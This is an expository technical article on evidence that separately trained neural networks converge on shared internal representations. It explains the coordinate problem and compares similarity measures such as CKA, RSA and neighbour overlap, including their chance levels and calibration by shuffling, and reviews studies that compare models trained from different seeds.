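# Evidence that different neural networks converge on shared representations

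## What it means for two networks to share a representation

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets through repeated small corrections on examples. Nobody chooses how the trained network will encode a photograph or a sentence internally. Two networks that start from different random weights, or learn from different data, could in principle do their jobs equally well with unrelated internal codes. In practice, the codes often resemble each other. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) went further in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposing that networks of quite different kinds are converging on one statistical model of reality. How much of this is true depends on what "resemble" means, and the word has at least six senses in the literature.

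Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, transforms it and passes on a new list. Each number is the activation of one unit, or neuron. The whole list that a layer produces for a given input is that input's representation at that layer. This representation is a vector, so a layer of 512 neurons places every input at a point in a 512-dimensional space. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve at a certain angle in an image. It usually corresponds to a direction in this space, meaning a weighted combination of neurons. The direction is sometimes a single neuron, but often it is not. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

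A seed sets the random starting point of a training run, so two runs with different seeds can differ only in that starting point. A modality is a kind of data, such as images, text, audio or video.

### The coordinate problem

Two networks can share a representation even when their activations differ on the same input, so checking whether the activations match is not a reliable test. A layer of two neurons illustrates the problem.

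Suppose two neurons have activations (2, 1) for a photo of a cat and (1, 2) for a photo of a car. The next layer computes a "cat score" by doubling the first activation and subtracting the second, which gives 3 for the cat and 0 for the car. If we swap the two neurons along with their outgoing weights, both scores stay the same, but the cat's vector becomes (1, 2), which was the car's vector in the original network. Comparing the raw activations would therefore match one network's cats with the other's cars, even though the two networks differ only in the order of their neurons.

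Rotating the space does the same thing less visibly, because each new neuron is then a blend of the two old ones:

| Version | Cat photo | Car photo | Weights in the next layer | Cat score (cat, car) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, −1) | 3, 0 |
| Neurons swapped | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) | 3, 0 |
| Rotated by about 53° | (0.4, 2.2) | (−1, 2) | (2, 1) | 3, 0 |

The distance between the cat and car photos is the same in all three versions, √2. This is why most similarity scores compare distances or angles between inputs and ignore the raw coordinates.

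Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, give the general rule for networks with two linear layers. If the first layer multiplies the input $x$ by a matrix $W_1$ and the second multiplies the result by $W_2$, then for any invertible matrix $Q$

$$(W_2 Q^{-1})(Q W_1)\,x = W_2 W_1 x.$$

The hidden representation changes from $W_1x$ to $QW_1x$, but the output stays the same. If $Q$ stretches the space unevenly, the distances between the representations of different inputs also change.

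Real networks have nonlinear steps between their layers, which limit the ways a representation can change without affecting the output. The ReLU, a common nonlinear step, replaces negative numbers with zero. It would turn the rotated car vector (−1, 2) into (0, 2) and give a cat score of 2, so the rotation would now change the output. Swapping neurons still never changes the output, and neither does multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by a positive number while dividing its outgoing weights by the same number.

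In transformers, the design behind current language models, the residual stream can still be rotated without changing the output. The residual stream is a vector shared by all the blocks, and each block reads it through one matrix and writes back to it through another. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the reading matrix can cancel a rotation before the nonlinear step and the writing matrix can restore it afterwards. LayerNorm, a rescaling step in some transformers, is an exception because it subtracts the mean and so singles out one direction. *QuaRot* (2024) rotates a language model's internals to make the model easier to compress, and the rotation itself doesn't change the output.

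Separate training runs seem to produce representations that are rotated relative to each other. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine runs of Pythia-70m, a small public language model, trained with different seeds. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few entries from a learned dictionary, on one run and applied it to another. It reconstructed the second run's activations less accurately than a constant guess at their average. A single rotation, fitted on one batch of activations, brought its performance almost back to its level on the original run. The fitted rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones. A failed match between raw activations is therefore no evidence of a real difference, though nobody has yet repeated the test on models above ten billion parameters.

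Researchers choose which differences between two representations to ignore. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) lists six families of transformation that researchers treat as harmless, from reordering the neurons, through rotation, up to any invertible linear map plus a shift. The argument for ignoring even this last family is that a following linear layer could undo any such map. But doing so makes almost any two representations count as equivalent once a layer has more neurons than there are test inputs.

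### Six senses of sameness

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) describes four levels at which two networks can be similar, each a matter of degree. At the functional level, the networks give the same outputs for the same inputs. At the algorithmic level, they reach those outputs by the same steps; for instance, every transformer that learns to sort a list might learn the same sorting procedure. At the representational level, they encode the same information; for example, every language model might keep track of a word's position in the text. At the implementation level, individual parts do the same specialised job, as when both networks have a neuron that responds to French text.

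Research on convergence cuts the matter slightly differently, and the six senses that matter for it are these:

- The same input-output behaviour, which is Gurnee and colleagues' functional level.
- Similar geometry: inputs that lie close together in one network also lie close together in the other. This asks for more than their representational level, where the same information counts as shared however each network arranges it.
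- Interchangeable layers. A researcher feeds one network's intermediate representation into the upper layers of another through a simple learned map, a procedure called stitching, and checks whether the hybrid still works.
- The same features, whether or not they sit in single neurons.
- The same algorithm.
- The same model of the world, meaning that what the networks share reflects the structure of whatever produced their data.

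### Which senses imply which

Identical behaviour puts almost no constraint on networks' internal geometry. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network to recognise handwritten digits, then adjusted its weights until the hidden representations of 1,024 training images, plotted together, formed a picture of two elephants. The network still assigned every training image to the same class as before. Such differences also arise without deliberate adjustment. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same image of a skull, one from an open-ended evolutionary search and one from ordinary training. In networks this small, each neuron's computation can be viewed as a picture, and the pictures differ radically between the two networks. The paper calls this a toy domain.

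In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) consider a large class of models that includes GPT-style language models. If two of these models assign exactly the same probability to every output, and their vectors span the whole representation space, then their final representations provably differ only by an invertible linear map. Trained networks never match exactly, though, and Nielsen and colleagues prove that a near match does not guarantee similar representations. They build pairs of models whose vectors for the possible answers are arranged differently, then lengthen those vectors. Both models become almost certain of the same answers, so the gap between their outputs shrinks towards zero while their representations remain as dissimilar as before. They also found pairs of networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard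 set of small images, that had similar accuracy but clearly dissimilar representations.

These results mostly show what is possible. Ordinary training does not produce such contrived representations, and Braun and colleagues offer a reason. In their linear networks, the solutions most robust to small random changes in the weights all have the same table of similarities between inputs, which the training data alone determine. So when separately trained networks have similar representational geometry, something besides equal performance must be narrowing the range of solutions.

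Similar geometry also does not guarantee similar behaviour, because later layers can use the same representations differently. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares 16 language models on 800 reasoning problems. On CKA, a similarity score from 0 to 1, the models' representations scored 0.875 before the point of decision and 0.274 after it.

Almudévar and Ortega (2026) prove in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity. This seems to contradict Braun and colleagues, but the two papers use different definitions. Almudévar and Ortega call two representations similar if they carry exactly the same information about the input, and functionally similar if an ideal reader could predict the answer equally well from either. Braun and colleagues look at what a network's own later layers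 actually do. Under either definition, functional similarity does not guarantee representational similarity. Two networks may tell cats from cars equally well even though one has discarded the colour of the background and the other has kept it.

Stitching is a test that falls between comparing function and comparing geometry. Almudévar and Ortega point out that success in one direction proves little, because a layer's input can always replace its output if the layer itself serves as the connecting map. Only success in both directions shows that two representations hold the same information about the task. Even when stitching works, the connecting map may not reproduce what the receiving layers normally get. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) fed late layers of small image networks into much earlier positions in other networks and still reached high accuracy.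 They suspect that the connecting map finds a different representation that happens to work.

Two networks that run the same complete algorithm must behave alike, but they may have no neurons in common, as the rotated example shows. Behaviour alone also doesn't reveal which algorithm a network runs. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found several algorithms that each fitted the internals of the same network, according to the causal tests researchers currently use. This makes it harder to show that two networks share an algorithm.

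None of the other five meanings of "shared representation" implies that two networks share a model of the world. Their representations may match because both networks learned the same accidental patterns from the same dataset. Both may also represent a distinction that has no name in any human language, a possibility that *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) raises.

### Agreement and convergence

Agreement is similarity between the representations of given networks. Convergence is agreement that grows as networks become larger, more capable or better trained, so only a series of networks can show it. Networks can agree without converging. For example, image networks generally learn edge-like filters in their first layer, which is agreement whether or not the similarity increases with size. Whether networks converge can also depend on how similarity is defined. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation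 Hypothesis?* (2026) finds convergence in the broad relations among inputs, but much weaker convergence under stricter definitions that require the distances between inputs to match.

How the networks differ also matters. They may differ in seed, size, architecture, training objective, data or modality, and Gurnee and colleagues add finer differences such as the order of the data and the optimiser. They treat a change of seed as the smallest change. Two runs that differ only in seed share everything else, and any of it could explain a resemblance. A network trained on photographs and one trained on text share much less, so agreement between them is harder to attribute to the set-up and is stronger evidence about the world that both kinds of data describe, though it may also reflect the people who took the photographs and wrote the text. If a feature fails to recur even across seeds, it is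 very unlikely to be one that every good network has to learn.

### Early history of the question

The idea that a network spreads a concept over many neurons goes back at least to Geoffrey Hinton's work in 1986. Direct comparison of modern networks began in 2015 with *Convergent Learning*, in which Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four image classifiers from different seeds, all with accuracy between 58.6 and 58.9 per cent. They paired each neuron in one network with the most correlated neuron in another. In the first layer, the best pairs correlated almost perfectly and the worst at about 0.3, so some features recurred and others belonged to one network only. Groups of neurons tended to span the same subspaces even when the individual neurons differed, which is an example of the coordinate problem. In 2020, Olah and colleagues proposed that similar features and circuits form across models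 and tasks. They called this universality, and it was the last of their three deliberately speculative claims about neural networks. They had found curve detectors in four image architectures, but called their evidence "anecdotal".

*Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) introduced two extreme scenarios to the debate. In the "snowflakes" scenario, every training run produces its own incompatible internal representations. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after Tolstoy's line that all happy families are alike, all successful networks have similar internal representations. The paper's stitching experiments favoured the Anna Karenina scenario. Huh and colleagues adopted it in their Platonic hypothesis, adding that successful networks share a model of reality. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a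 survey of research on network internals, lists universality and the Platonic hypothesis among the field's core hypotheses. Neuroscientists now debate a still broader version that includes brains, which *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes and then disputes.

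## How similarity between representations is measured

Every measure of representational similarity starts from two tables of vectors, $X$ and $Y$. A researcher runs $n$ inputs through two networks and records one vector per input from each. The vectors from network A form the rows of $X$, and those from network B form the rows of $Y$. Row $i$ of both tables comes from the same input, or from a matching pair such as a photograph and its caption. The tables may have different numbers of columns, because the networks may have different numbers of neurons.

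The measures use different information from these tables, so a difference between two networks can affect one measure but not another. The same pair of networks can score 0.999 on one measure and 0 on another.

### Five measures

Neighbour overlap compares who is close to whom. For each input $i$, let $N_A(i)$ be the set of its $k$ nearest neighbours in network A and $N_B(i)$ the same for network B. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two sets have in common:

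$$\text{neighbour overlap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

Huh and colleagues made this their main measure, with $k=10$. They had first tried CKA, which showed only a very weak trend. They argue that CKA is too strict because the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. The argument is reasonable, but they chose their measure after seeing CKA's weak result, which is a good reason to check their findings with several measures.

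RSA (representational similarity analysis) comes from neuroscience. It lists the distances between all $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of inputs in each network and correlates the two lists. The common version uses Spearman's correlation, which replaces each distance by its rank in the list:

$$\text{RSA} = \operatorname{corr}\big(\operatorname{rank}(D_A),\ \operatorname{rank}(D_B)\big)$$

Here $D_A$ and $D_B$ are the two lists of distances.

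CKA (centered kernel alignment) compares kernels, the tables of similarities between every pair of inputs. The first step is to subtract the average vector from every row of $X$ and $Y$, so that the cloud of points is centred on zero. The kernel of network A is then $K = XX^\top$. Its entry $K_{ij}$ is the dot product of the vectors for inputs $i$ and $j$, which is positive when the two lie on the same side of the centre and negative when they lie on opposite sides. With $L = YY^\top$ for network B, linear CKA is

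$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij}L_{ij}^2}} = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If each kernel is read as one long vector, CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) points out. It runs from 0 to 1. Other versions replace the dot product with a function that fades quickly with distance, which gives nearby pairs more weight.

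Procrustes distance takes the most literal approach. It rotates or reflects one cloud of points onto the other as closely as possible and measures the mismatch that remains:

$$d = \min_{Q}\|X - YQ\|_F$$

where $Q$ ranges over all rotations and reflections. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, turn this into a similarity score by computing $1 - d/\|Y\|_F$ on the centred tables. The score is 1 for a perfect fit and can be negative for a bad one.

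Spanning-tree overlap is the newest of the five, introduced in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* as a global counterpart to neighbour overlap. A minimum spanning tree connects all the inputs with the least total length of link. One way to build it is to go through the pairs of inputs from closest to farthest and add a link whenever its two ends are not yet connected. The result always has $n-1$ links. If $T_A$ and $T_B$ are the sets of links in the two networks, then

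$$\text{spanning-tree overlap} = \frac{|T_A\cap T_B|}{n-1}$$

Neither this measure nor neighbour overlap asks whether the shared links have similar lengths. The same paper therefore adds stricter versions of both, which multiply each shared link by a weight

$$w_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{|\log \tilde d_A(i,j)-\log \tilde d_B(i,j)|}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\tilde d$ is the distance divided by the network's 90th-percentile distance. The setting $\tau$ controls the strictness. If one network puts two inputs twice as far apart as the other does, their link keeps half its weight at $\tau=1$ and practically none at $\tau=0.01$.

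### What each measure ignores

Three kinds of change matter most here. Rotation turns the whole space, as in the earlier example of the cat and the car. Uniform rescaling multiplies every activation by the same number. Order-preserving stretching applies the same increasing function, such as squaring, to every distance, which keeps their order from shortest to longest.

| Measure | Rotation | Uniform rescaling | Order-preserving stretching |
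|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour overlap | ignored | ignored | ignored |
| Spanning-tree overlap | ignored | ignored | ignored |
| RSA with ranks | ignored | ignored | ignored |
| Linear CKA | ignored | ignored | changes the score |
| Procrustes distance | ignored | changes the score, unless both tables are first scaled to the same size | changes the score |

Neighbour overlap is the most permissive of the five measures, since it stays the same even if the distances from each input are stretched by a different rule.

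These measures are all sensitive to uneven stretching of the space, such as doubling one neuron's activations and leaving the rest alone. Older methods based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA) are unaffected by this or any other invertible linear map. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) brought CKA into the field as an alternative. The paper proves the limitation mentioned earlier, that a measure unaffected by all such maps can't tell wide layers apart when there are too few inputs. It also argues that scale carries information. Gradient descent, the standard training method, learns first along the directions in which the data vary most, and networks trained from different seeds develop similar directions of large variation, a similarity that CCA discards.

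The main test in "Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" (Kornblith et al., 2019) used ten copies of a ten-layer image network, trained from different seeds. For each layer in one copy, the most similar layer in another should be the one at the same depth. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) identified the right layer 99.3 per cent of the time, compared with 45.4 per cent for linear regression and 15.1 per cent for the best method based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA). The gap was much smaller for transformers, where every method did reasonably well, so the result doesn't show that CKA is better everywhere.

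*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) gives another reason to keep some sensitivity to scale. Batch normalisation, a common step in image networks, is an invertible linear map, and it changes how a network behaves. But *Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out a drawback of this sensitivity, which is that CKA and RSA both change when a network holds two copies of the same feature, or represents one feature more strongly than another network does. A low CKA score can therefore mean that two networks have the same features in different proportions.

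### Two worked examples

Two examples show how much scores from different measures can differ. In both, each network has a single neuron, so it represents every input as a point on a line. Linear CKA then equals the squared Pearson correlation between the two networks' sets of positions.

In the stretched line, network A places four inputs at 0, 1, 3 and 7, and network B places them at 0, 1, 10 and 100:

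| Pair of inputs | 1–2 | 2–3 | 1–3 | 3–4 | 2–4 | 1–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance in A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Distance in B | 1 | 9 | 10 | 90 | 99 | 100 |

The distances increase from left to right in both rows, so their order is identical. Neighbour overlap is therefore 1 for every $k$, and spanning-tree overlap and rank-based RSA are also 1. The correlation between the positions is about 0.948, which makes CKA about 0.90. CKA is below 1 because the inputs are more evenly spaced in A than in B, where the first three are close together and the fourth is far away.

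The scrambled clusters have the opposite problem. Eight inputs form two clusters of four, 100 apart. Within each cluster, network A places inputs a, b, c and d at 0, 1, 3 and 4, while network B swaps b and c, placing a, b, c and d at 0, 3, 1 and 4. The nearest neighbour of a is b in A and c in B. The nearest neighbour also changes for the other three inputs in each cluster, so neighbour overlap at $k=1$ is 0. But the correlation between positions is 0.9996 and CKA is about 0.999, because nearly all the variation comes from the gap between the clusters.

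| Measure | Stretched line | Scrambled clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour overlap, $k=1$ | 1 | 0 |
| Spanning-tree overlap | 1 | 0.43 |
| RSA with ranks | 1 | 0.86 |
| Linear CKA | 0.90 | 0.999 |
| Procrustes similarity, both scaled to the same size | 0.68 | 0.97 |

The choice of $k$ matters as much as the choice of measure. At $k=3$, each input's neighbours in the scrambled clusters are the other three members of its cluster, so neighbour overlap rises from 0 to 1. The effect of $k$ also depends on the number of inputs. Ten neighbours are about the closest 1 per cent of 1,024 inputs but the closest 0.001 per cent of a million, which is a much finer test.

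Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give a formula that accounts for the contrast. Suppose the squared distances in B are a smooth stretching of those in A plus random errors with variance $\sigma^2$. When both effects are small and there are many inputs,

$$1-\text{CKA} \approx (1-\text{CKA}_{\text{stretching}}) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\varsigma^2}$$

where $\text{CKA}_{\text{stretching}}$ is the score that the stretching alone would give, and $\varsigma$ is the overall spread of the stretched distances. Stretching lowers CKA directly, but errors hardly matter if they are small compared with the whole cloud of points. For neighbour overlap it is the other way round. Stretching costs nothing, and even a tiny error counts if it pushes one input out of another's nearest $k$.

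### Which kinds of agreement imply which

Shi and colleagues also put the possible criteria in order of strength. One criterion is stronger than another if every pair of networks that passes it also passes the other. For exact agreement, the main chain runs from strongest to weakest as follows:

1. All distances are the same.
2. All distances are the same up to one common scale factor, which is what a CKA of exactly 1 means.
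3. All distances come in the same order, which is what a rank-based RSA of exactly 1 means.
4. Each input ranks all the others by distance in the same way.
5. Each input has the same $k$ nearest neighbours, which is what a neighbour overlap of exactly 1 means.

Each level implies those below it but not those above it. The stretched line, for example, meets the third level but not the second.

If all distances come in the same order in two networks, their spanning trees must be identical, but networks can have the same trees without the same neighbours, and vice versa. Shi and colleagues prove this with two examples. In the first, four points almost form a rectangle. The two short sides are about 1 long and the top is 2, while the bottom is 2.1 in one network and 1.9 in the other. The spanning tree uses both short sides and the shorter of the long sides, so it includes the top in one network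 and the bottom in the other. Yet the distances from each corner to the other three come in the same order in both networks, because the top and bottom share no corner and so are never compared. In the second example, they take points in a row and move the one at the end farther away. The tree is the same chain as before, but the next point in the row has lost a near neighbour.

The two measures still have a lot in common, because a spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. Spanning-tree overlap therefore can't fall below half of the neighbour overlap at $k=1$, and it is less global than its construction suggests. Only the remaining links, which join separate groups of nearest neighbours, add information about the larger layout. In the scrambled clusters, the three links that the two trees share all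 join separate groups.

Real networks never agree exactly, and the ranking of criteria by strength can fail once scores below 1 are accepted. CKA is a stronger criterion than neighbour overlap when a perfect score is required, but the scrambled clusters have a CKA of at least 0.99 and a neighbour overlap of 0 at $k=1$. Neighbours therefore need to be checked directly even when CKA is high.

In Huh and colleagues' idealised argument for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, networks converge until they agree on all distances, which is the strongest kind of agreement in this ordering. Their main evidence is an increase in neighbour overlap, which is among the weakest kinds of agreement. The hypothesis predicts this increase, but it would also appear if networks came to share only their neighbourhoods.

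### Chance levels

A raw score means little until one knows what unrelated networks would get. For neighbour overlap the answer is easy to work out. If the networks are unrelated, each of an input's $k$ neighbours in A has a probability of $k/(n-1)$ of also being among its $k$ neighbours in B. The expected overlap is therefore

$$\frac{k}{n-1}$$

which is about 0.0098 for $k=10$ and $n=1024$. The number of neurons doesn't enter into it.

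CKA behaves differently because its numerator adds up the squares of all the entries of $X^\top Y$, one for each pair of a neuron in A and a neuron in B. Over a finite set of inputs, two unrelated neurons will show some small positive or negative correlation by chance. Squaring makes these chance correlations positive, so they add up instead of cancelling, and wider networks have more pairs. Gröger and colleagues prove that for independent representations whose neurons are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the expected sum of squared covariances is $d_A d_B/(n-1)$, where $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the numbers of neurons and $n$ is the number of inputs. After normalisation, the score expected by chance grows roughly in proportion to width divided by sample size.

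Shi and colleagues give the exact value when the pairing between inputs is random:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{CKA}] = \frac{\sqrt{r_A\, r_B}}{n-1}$$

Here $r$ is the participation ratio, an effective number of dimensions. It equals 5 if a representation varies equally along five directions and not at all along any others. In the stretched line example, both networks have one dimension and there are four inputs, so the chance level is one third, and the CKA of 0.90 looks less impressive. For pure Gaussian noise with $n$ inputs and $d$ neurons in each network, the formula gives about $d/(n+d)$. Two networks of 1,024 neurons compared on 1,024 inputs would therefore score about 0.5 even if their representations were unrelated.

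Measured CKA can also be too high when the networks really are related. Gröger and colleagues consider pairs of representations that share part of their signal and have a true CKA of, say, 0.25. They prove that the measured CKA approaches 1 if the width grows without limit while the number of inputs stays fixed. This happens because random vectors in a space with very many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to each other and nearly equal in length, so every kernel has nearly equal numbers on the diagonal and numbers close to zero elsewhere.

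Since larger networks are usually wider, this effect could be mistaken for convergence. Two remedies are to use many more inputs than dimensions, or to use debiased CKA, which leaves out the diagonal of the kernel (each input's similarity to itself) and corrects the remaining sum so that the expected value under random pairing is exactly zero. In Gröger and colleagues' tests, RSA needed no such correction because its chance level stayed near zero at every width, but the chance level of Procrustes similarity rose with width.

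### The best of many layers

Nobody knows in advance which layer of one network corresponds to which layer of another, so researchers commonly compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score, as Huh and colleagues did. For two networks with 24 and 32 layers, the reported score is the highest of 768.

The highest of many scores is inflated even if every single score is pure chance. If 768 chance scores were independent and followed a bell curve, the highest would lie about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, against about 1.0 for the highest of four. Scores from neighbouring layers are in fact correlated, which weakens the effect. But Gröger and colleagues derive an upper bound that holds without independence:

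$$\mathbb{E}[\text{highest score}] \le \mu + C\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

where $M$ is the number of layer pairs, $\mu$ the average chance score, $\sigma$ a measure of how much chance scores vary, and $C$ a constant. The bound grows slowly with depth. Deeper networks also tend to be wider, so the search for the best layer pair often works on chance scores that are already too high.

### Calibration by shuffling

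Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with one procedure, which works for any similarity measure. For a single pair of layers it has four steps:

1. Compute the ordinary score $s$ with the inputs correctly paired.
2. Shuffle the rows of $Y$, so that the photograph of a cat is now paired with, say, the caption of a bridge, and compute the score again. Repeat this $K$ times, with $K=200$ or more. Shuffling destroys the relationship between the networks but leaves each network's own geometry, width and effective dimension unchanged.
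3. Put all $K+1$ scores in order and find the threshold $\tau$ that separates the top 5 per cent from the rest. With $K=200$, this is the 191st of 201 scores, counting from the lowest.
4. Rescale the original score so that the threshold becomes 0 and the highest possible score $s_{\max}$, usually 1, stays where it is:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{s_{\max}-\tau},\ 0\right)$$

A raw CKA of 0.60 becomes 0.20 if the threshold is 0.50, and 0.56 if the threshold is 0.10. If the two networks are unrelated, the calibrated score will be above zero at most 5 per cent of the time. This guarantee holds only if all pairings would be equally likely in the absence of a relationship. Data that come in groups, such as ten photographs of the same dog, violate that condition, so the shuffling has to take the groups into account.

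When the reported score is the highest over many layer pairs, each shuffle in step 2 applies the same reordering to every layer of network B, recomputes the score for every layer pair and keeps the highest. The threshold then comes from these highest scores, so the reported score is compared with scores selected in the same way.

Gröger and colleagues first tested the procedure on artificial data, where the right answer is known. They generated pairs of unrelated representations from Gaussian noise and from two distributions with more extreme values, using 128 to 4,096 inputs and 128 to 2,048 dimensions. Raw CKA rose steadily with the ratio of dimensions to inputs, while the calibrated scores stayed at zero and the false positive rate stayed at or below 5 per cent. They then added a shared signal of varying strength. Calibrated scores detected it quickly as it grew stronger, so the correction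 did not suppress all similarity. When noise overwhelmed the signal, raw scores were still around 0.4 to 0.6, while calibrated scores fell to almost zero.

One test of the search over layers used pairs of artificial networks with 2 to 128 layers of pure noise and eight times as many dimensions as inputs. The highest raw CKA score increased with the number of layers, and so did the highest score after each layer pair was calibrated separately. Only calibrating the highest score itself removed this increase.

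Two further checks support the method. On artificial data, calibrated CKA closely matched debiased CKA, which makes the same correction algebraically. Among real image networks from the same families, compared on the same 1,024 images, the threshold rose with the combined width of the two networks (correlation 0.88), so the correction adapts to the networks being compared.

Shi and colleagues accept calibration for a single pair of layers but object to applying it to the highest score across layer pairs. Each layer pair has its own chance level for CKA, and the threshold for the highest score ends up close to the largest of these levels, which they confirmed in four families of language models. The layers with the largest chance level may not be the ones that produced the highest real score, so calibration may subtract too much. For example, if a pair of small models has a highest CKA of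 0.40 and a threshold of 0.10, while a pair of large models has 0.45 and 0.25, the calibrated scores are 0.33 and 0.27. The large models then look less similar than the small ones, even if the layers that actually matched had a low chance level in both cases.

Without debiasing, CKA's chance level varies between pairs of layers, so comparing its scores can be misleading. Neighbour overlap and debiased CKA are much less affected because their chance level is the same for every pair. This matters to the dispute over the Platonic hypothesis because calibration removes most of the upward trend in CKA between vision and language models but leaves the trend in neighbour overlap intact.

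## Agreement between networks trained on the same kind of data

### Different seeds

In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) trained ten copies of each of two small image classifiers on CIFAR-10, changing only the random initial weights. The copies were about equally accurate. Those of the first design, All-CNN-C, all scored between 84.4 and 85.9 per cent. The researchers then ran the same 1,000 test images, 100 from each of ten categories, through every copy and compared the copies layer by layer with a form of RSA. Its score is a squared correlation, the share of variance that the distances between images in one copy have in common with those in another.

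Copies of the same network trained from different random seeds were very similar in the first layer and became less similar with depth. Shared variance fell to 44 per cent in All-CNN-C and 71 per cent in the other design. In AlexNet, a larger network trained on a much bigger set of photographs, it fell to 62 per cent. Changing the seed made about as much difference as training on entirely separate images of the same categories.

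The networks differed mostly in how they arranged images within each category. In the last layer of All-CNN-C, the average positions of the ten categories shared 88 per cent of their variance across networks, compared with 44 per cent for individual images. A classifier has to separate cats from cars, but it gains nothing from placing one cat in a particular position relative to another, so the random seed can determine those positions. This is a mild version of the scrambled clusters in the previous section. Agreement also fell during training as the networks got better at the task, which is the opposite of convergence. Mehrer and colleagues did not correct for chance, but this hardly matters because the chance level of RSA is close to zero. However, a task with only ten possible answers lets the seed determine an unusually large part of the representation.

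For language models, the main study is by Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*. They compared outputs, not activations. A language model gives every token (a word or piece of a word) a probability of coming next. If two seeds give token $s$ the probabilities $p(s)$ and $q(s)$ after the same text, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is

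$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_s p(s)\log\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$$

It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. If one model gives "tea" 0.9 and "coffee" 0.1 while the other gives each 0.5, it is about 0.37. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged the divergence over 4,662 tokens of held-out text and over pairs of seeds, using five seeds for each of five sizes of Pythia model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters (the adjustable weights). Agreement went through four phases:

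| Training steps | What the models are doing | Agreement between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Giving all tokens nearly equal probability | Almost constant |
| 16 to 256 | Learning how common each token is, whatever the context | Rises sharply |
| 256 to 2,000 | Starting to use the context | Falls sharply |
| 2,000 onwards | Getting better at using text from much earlier in the passage | Rises slowly in larger models, hardly at all in the smallest |

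The third phase is surprising because every model's predictions keep improving throughout. Apparently the seeds all learn the same word frequencies first, then differ at first in how they use context. The smallest models end with roughly the divergence they had before training. Two untrained models agree quite well because both spread their probability evenly, so low divergence is not in itself a sign of shared knowledge.

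In the late phase, agreement grows with further training, and it grows faster in larger models. This is convergence of behaviour, however, and nearly identical outputs don't guarantee similar representations, as Nielsen and colleagues' proof, described earlier, shows. Fehlauer and colleagues also note that the gradual increase in the learning rate at the start of training may have distorted the early phases.

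Agreement also varied greatly between words. For frequent tokens, it levelled off at a high value during the third phase. For rare tokens, it fell sharply and ended training lower than it began. Determiners, pronouns and prepositions ended with more agreement than nouns, verbs and adjectives. This fits poorly with the idea of a shared model of the world, because nouns and rare words convey much of a text's information about the world. Larger models may well agree more on these words, but the largest model in the study has 410 million parameters, far fewer than current models.

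Fewer studies compare the internals of language models across seeds, and their comparisons are less direct. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 3 million parameters four times. They estimated how small changes to each of its 16 attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, would affect the prediction of individual tokens. The plotted results had very similar overall shapes across the four runs, judged by eye. *Logic Before Language* (2026) reports that the pattern of CKA scores among a model's own layers was almost the same for three seeds, with correlations above 0.99. This similarity among layers is weak evidence of a shared representation, because two networks can have the same relations among their layers and still arrange the inputs differently.

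### Are all strong models alike?

Kornblith and colleagues found in 2019 that image networks trained from different random seeds agree more when they are wider. They measured agreement with centered kernel alignment (CKA), whose chance level also rises with width, so some of the increase may not be real. Huh and colleagues avoided this problem when they compared 78 image networks by using neighbour overlap. For each of 1,000 photographs of places, they measured what share of its ten nearest neighbours two networks had in common, which would be about 1 per cent by chance.

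Huh and colleagues grouped the networks by how many of 19 other image classification tasks each could solve, counting a task as solved if the network reached at least 80 per cent of the best score among the networks. They then averaged the overlap in neighbours within each group. Networks that solved more tasks had more neighbours in common, and the researchers concluded that "all strong models are alike", whereas weak ones differ from one another.

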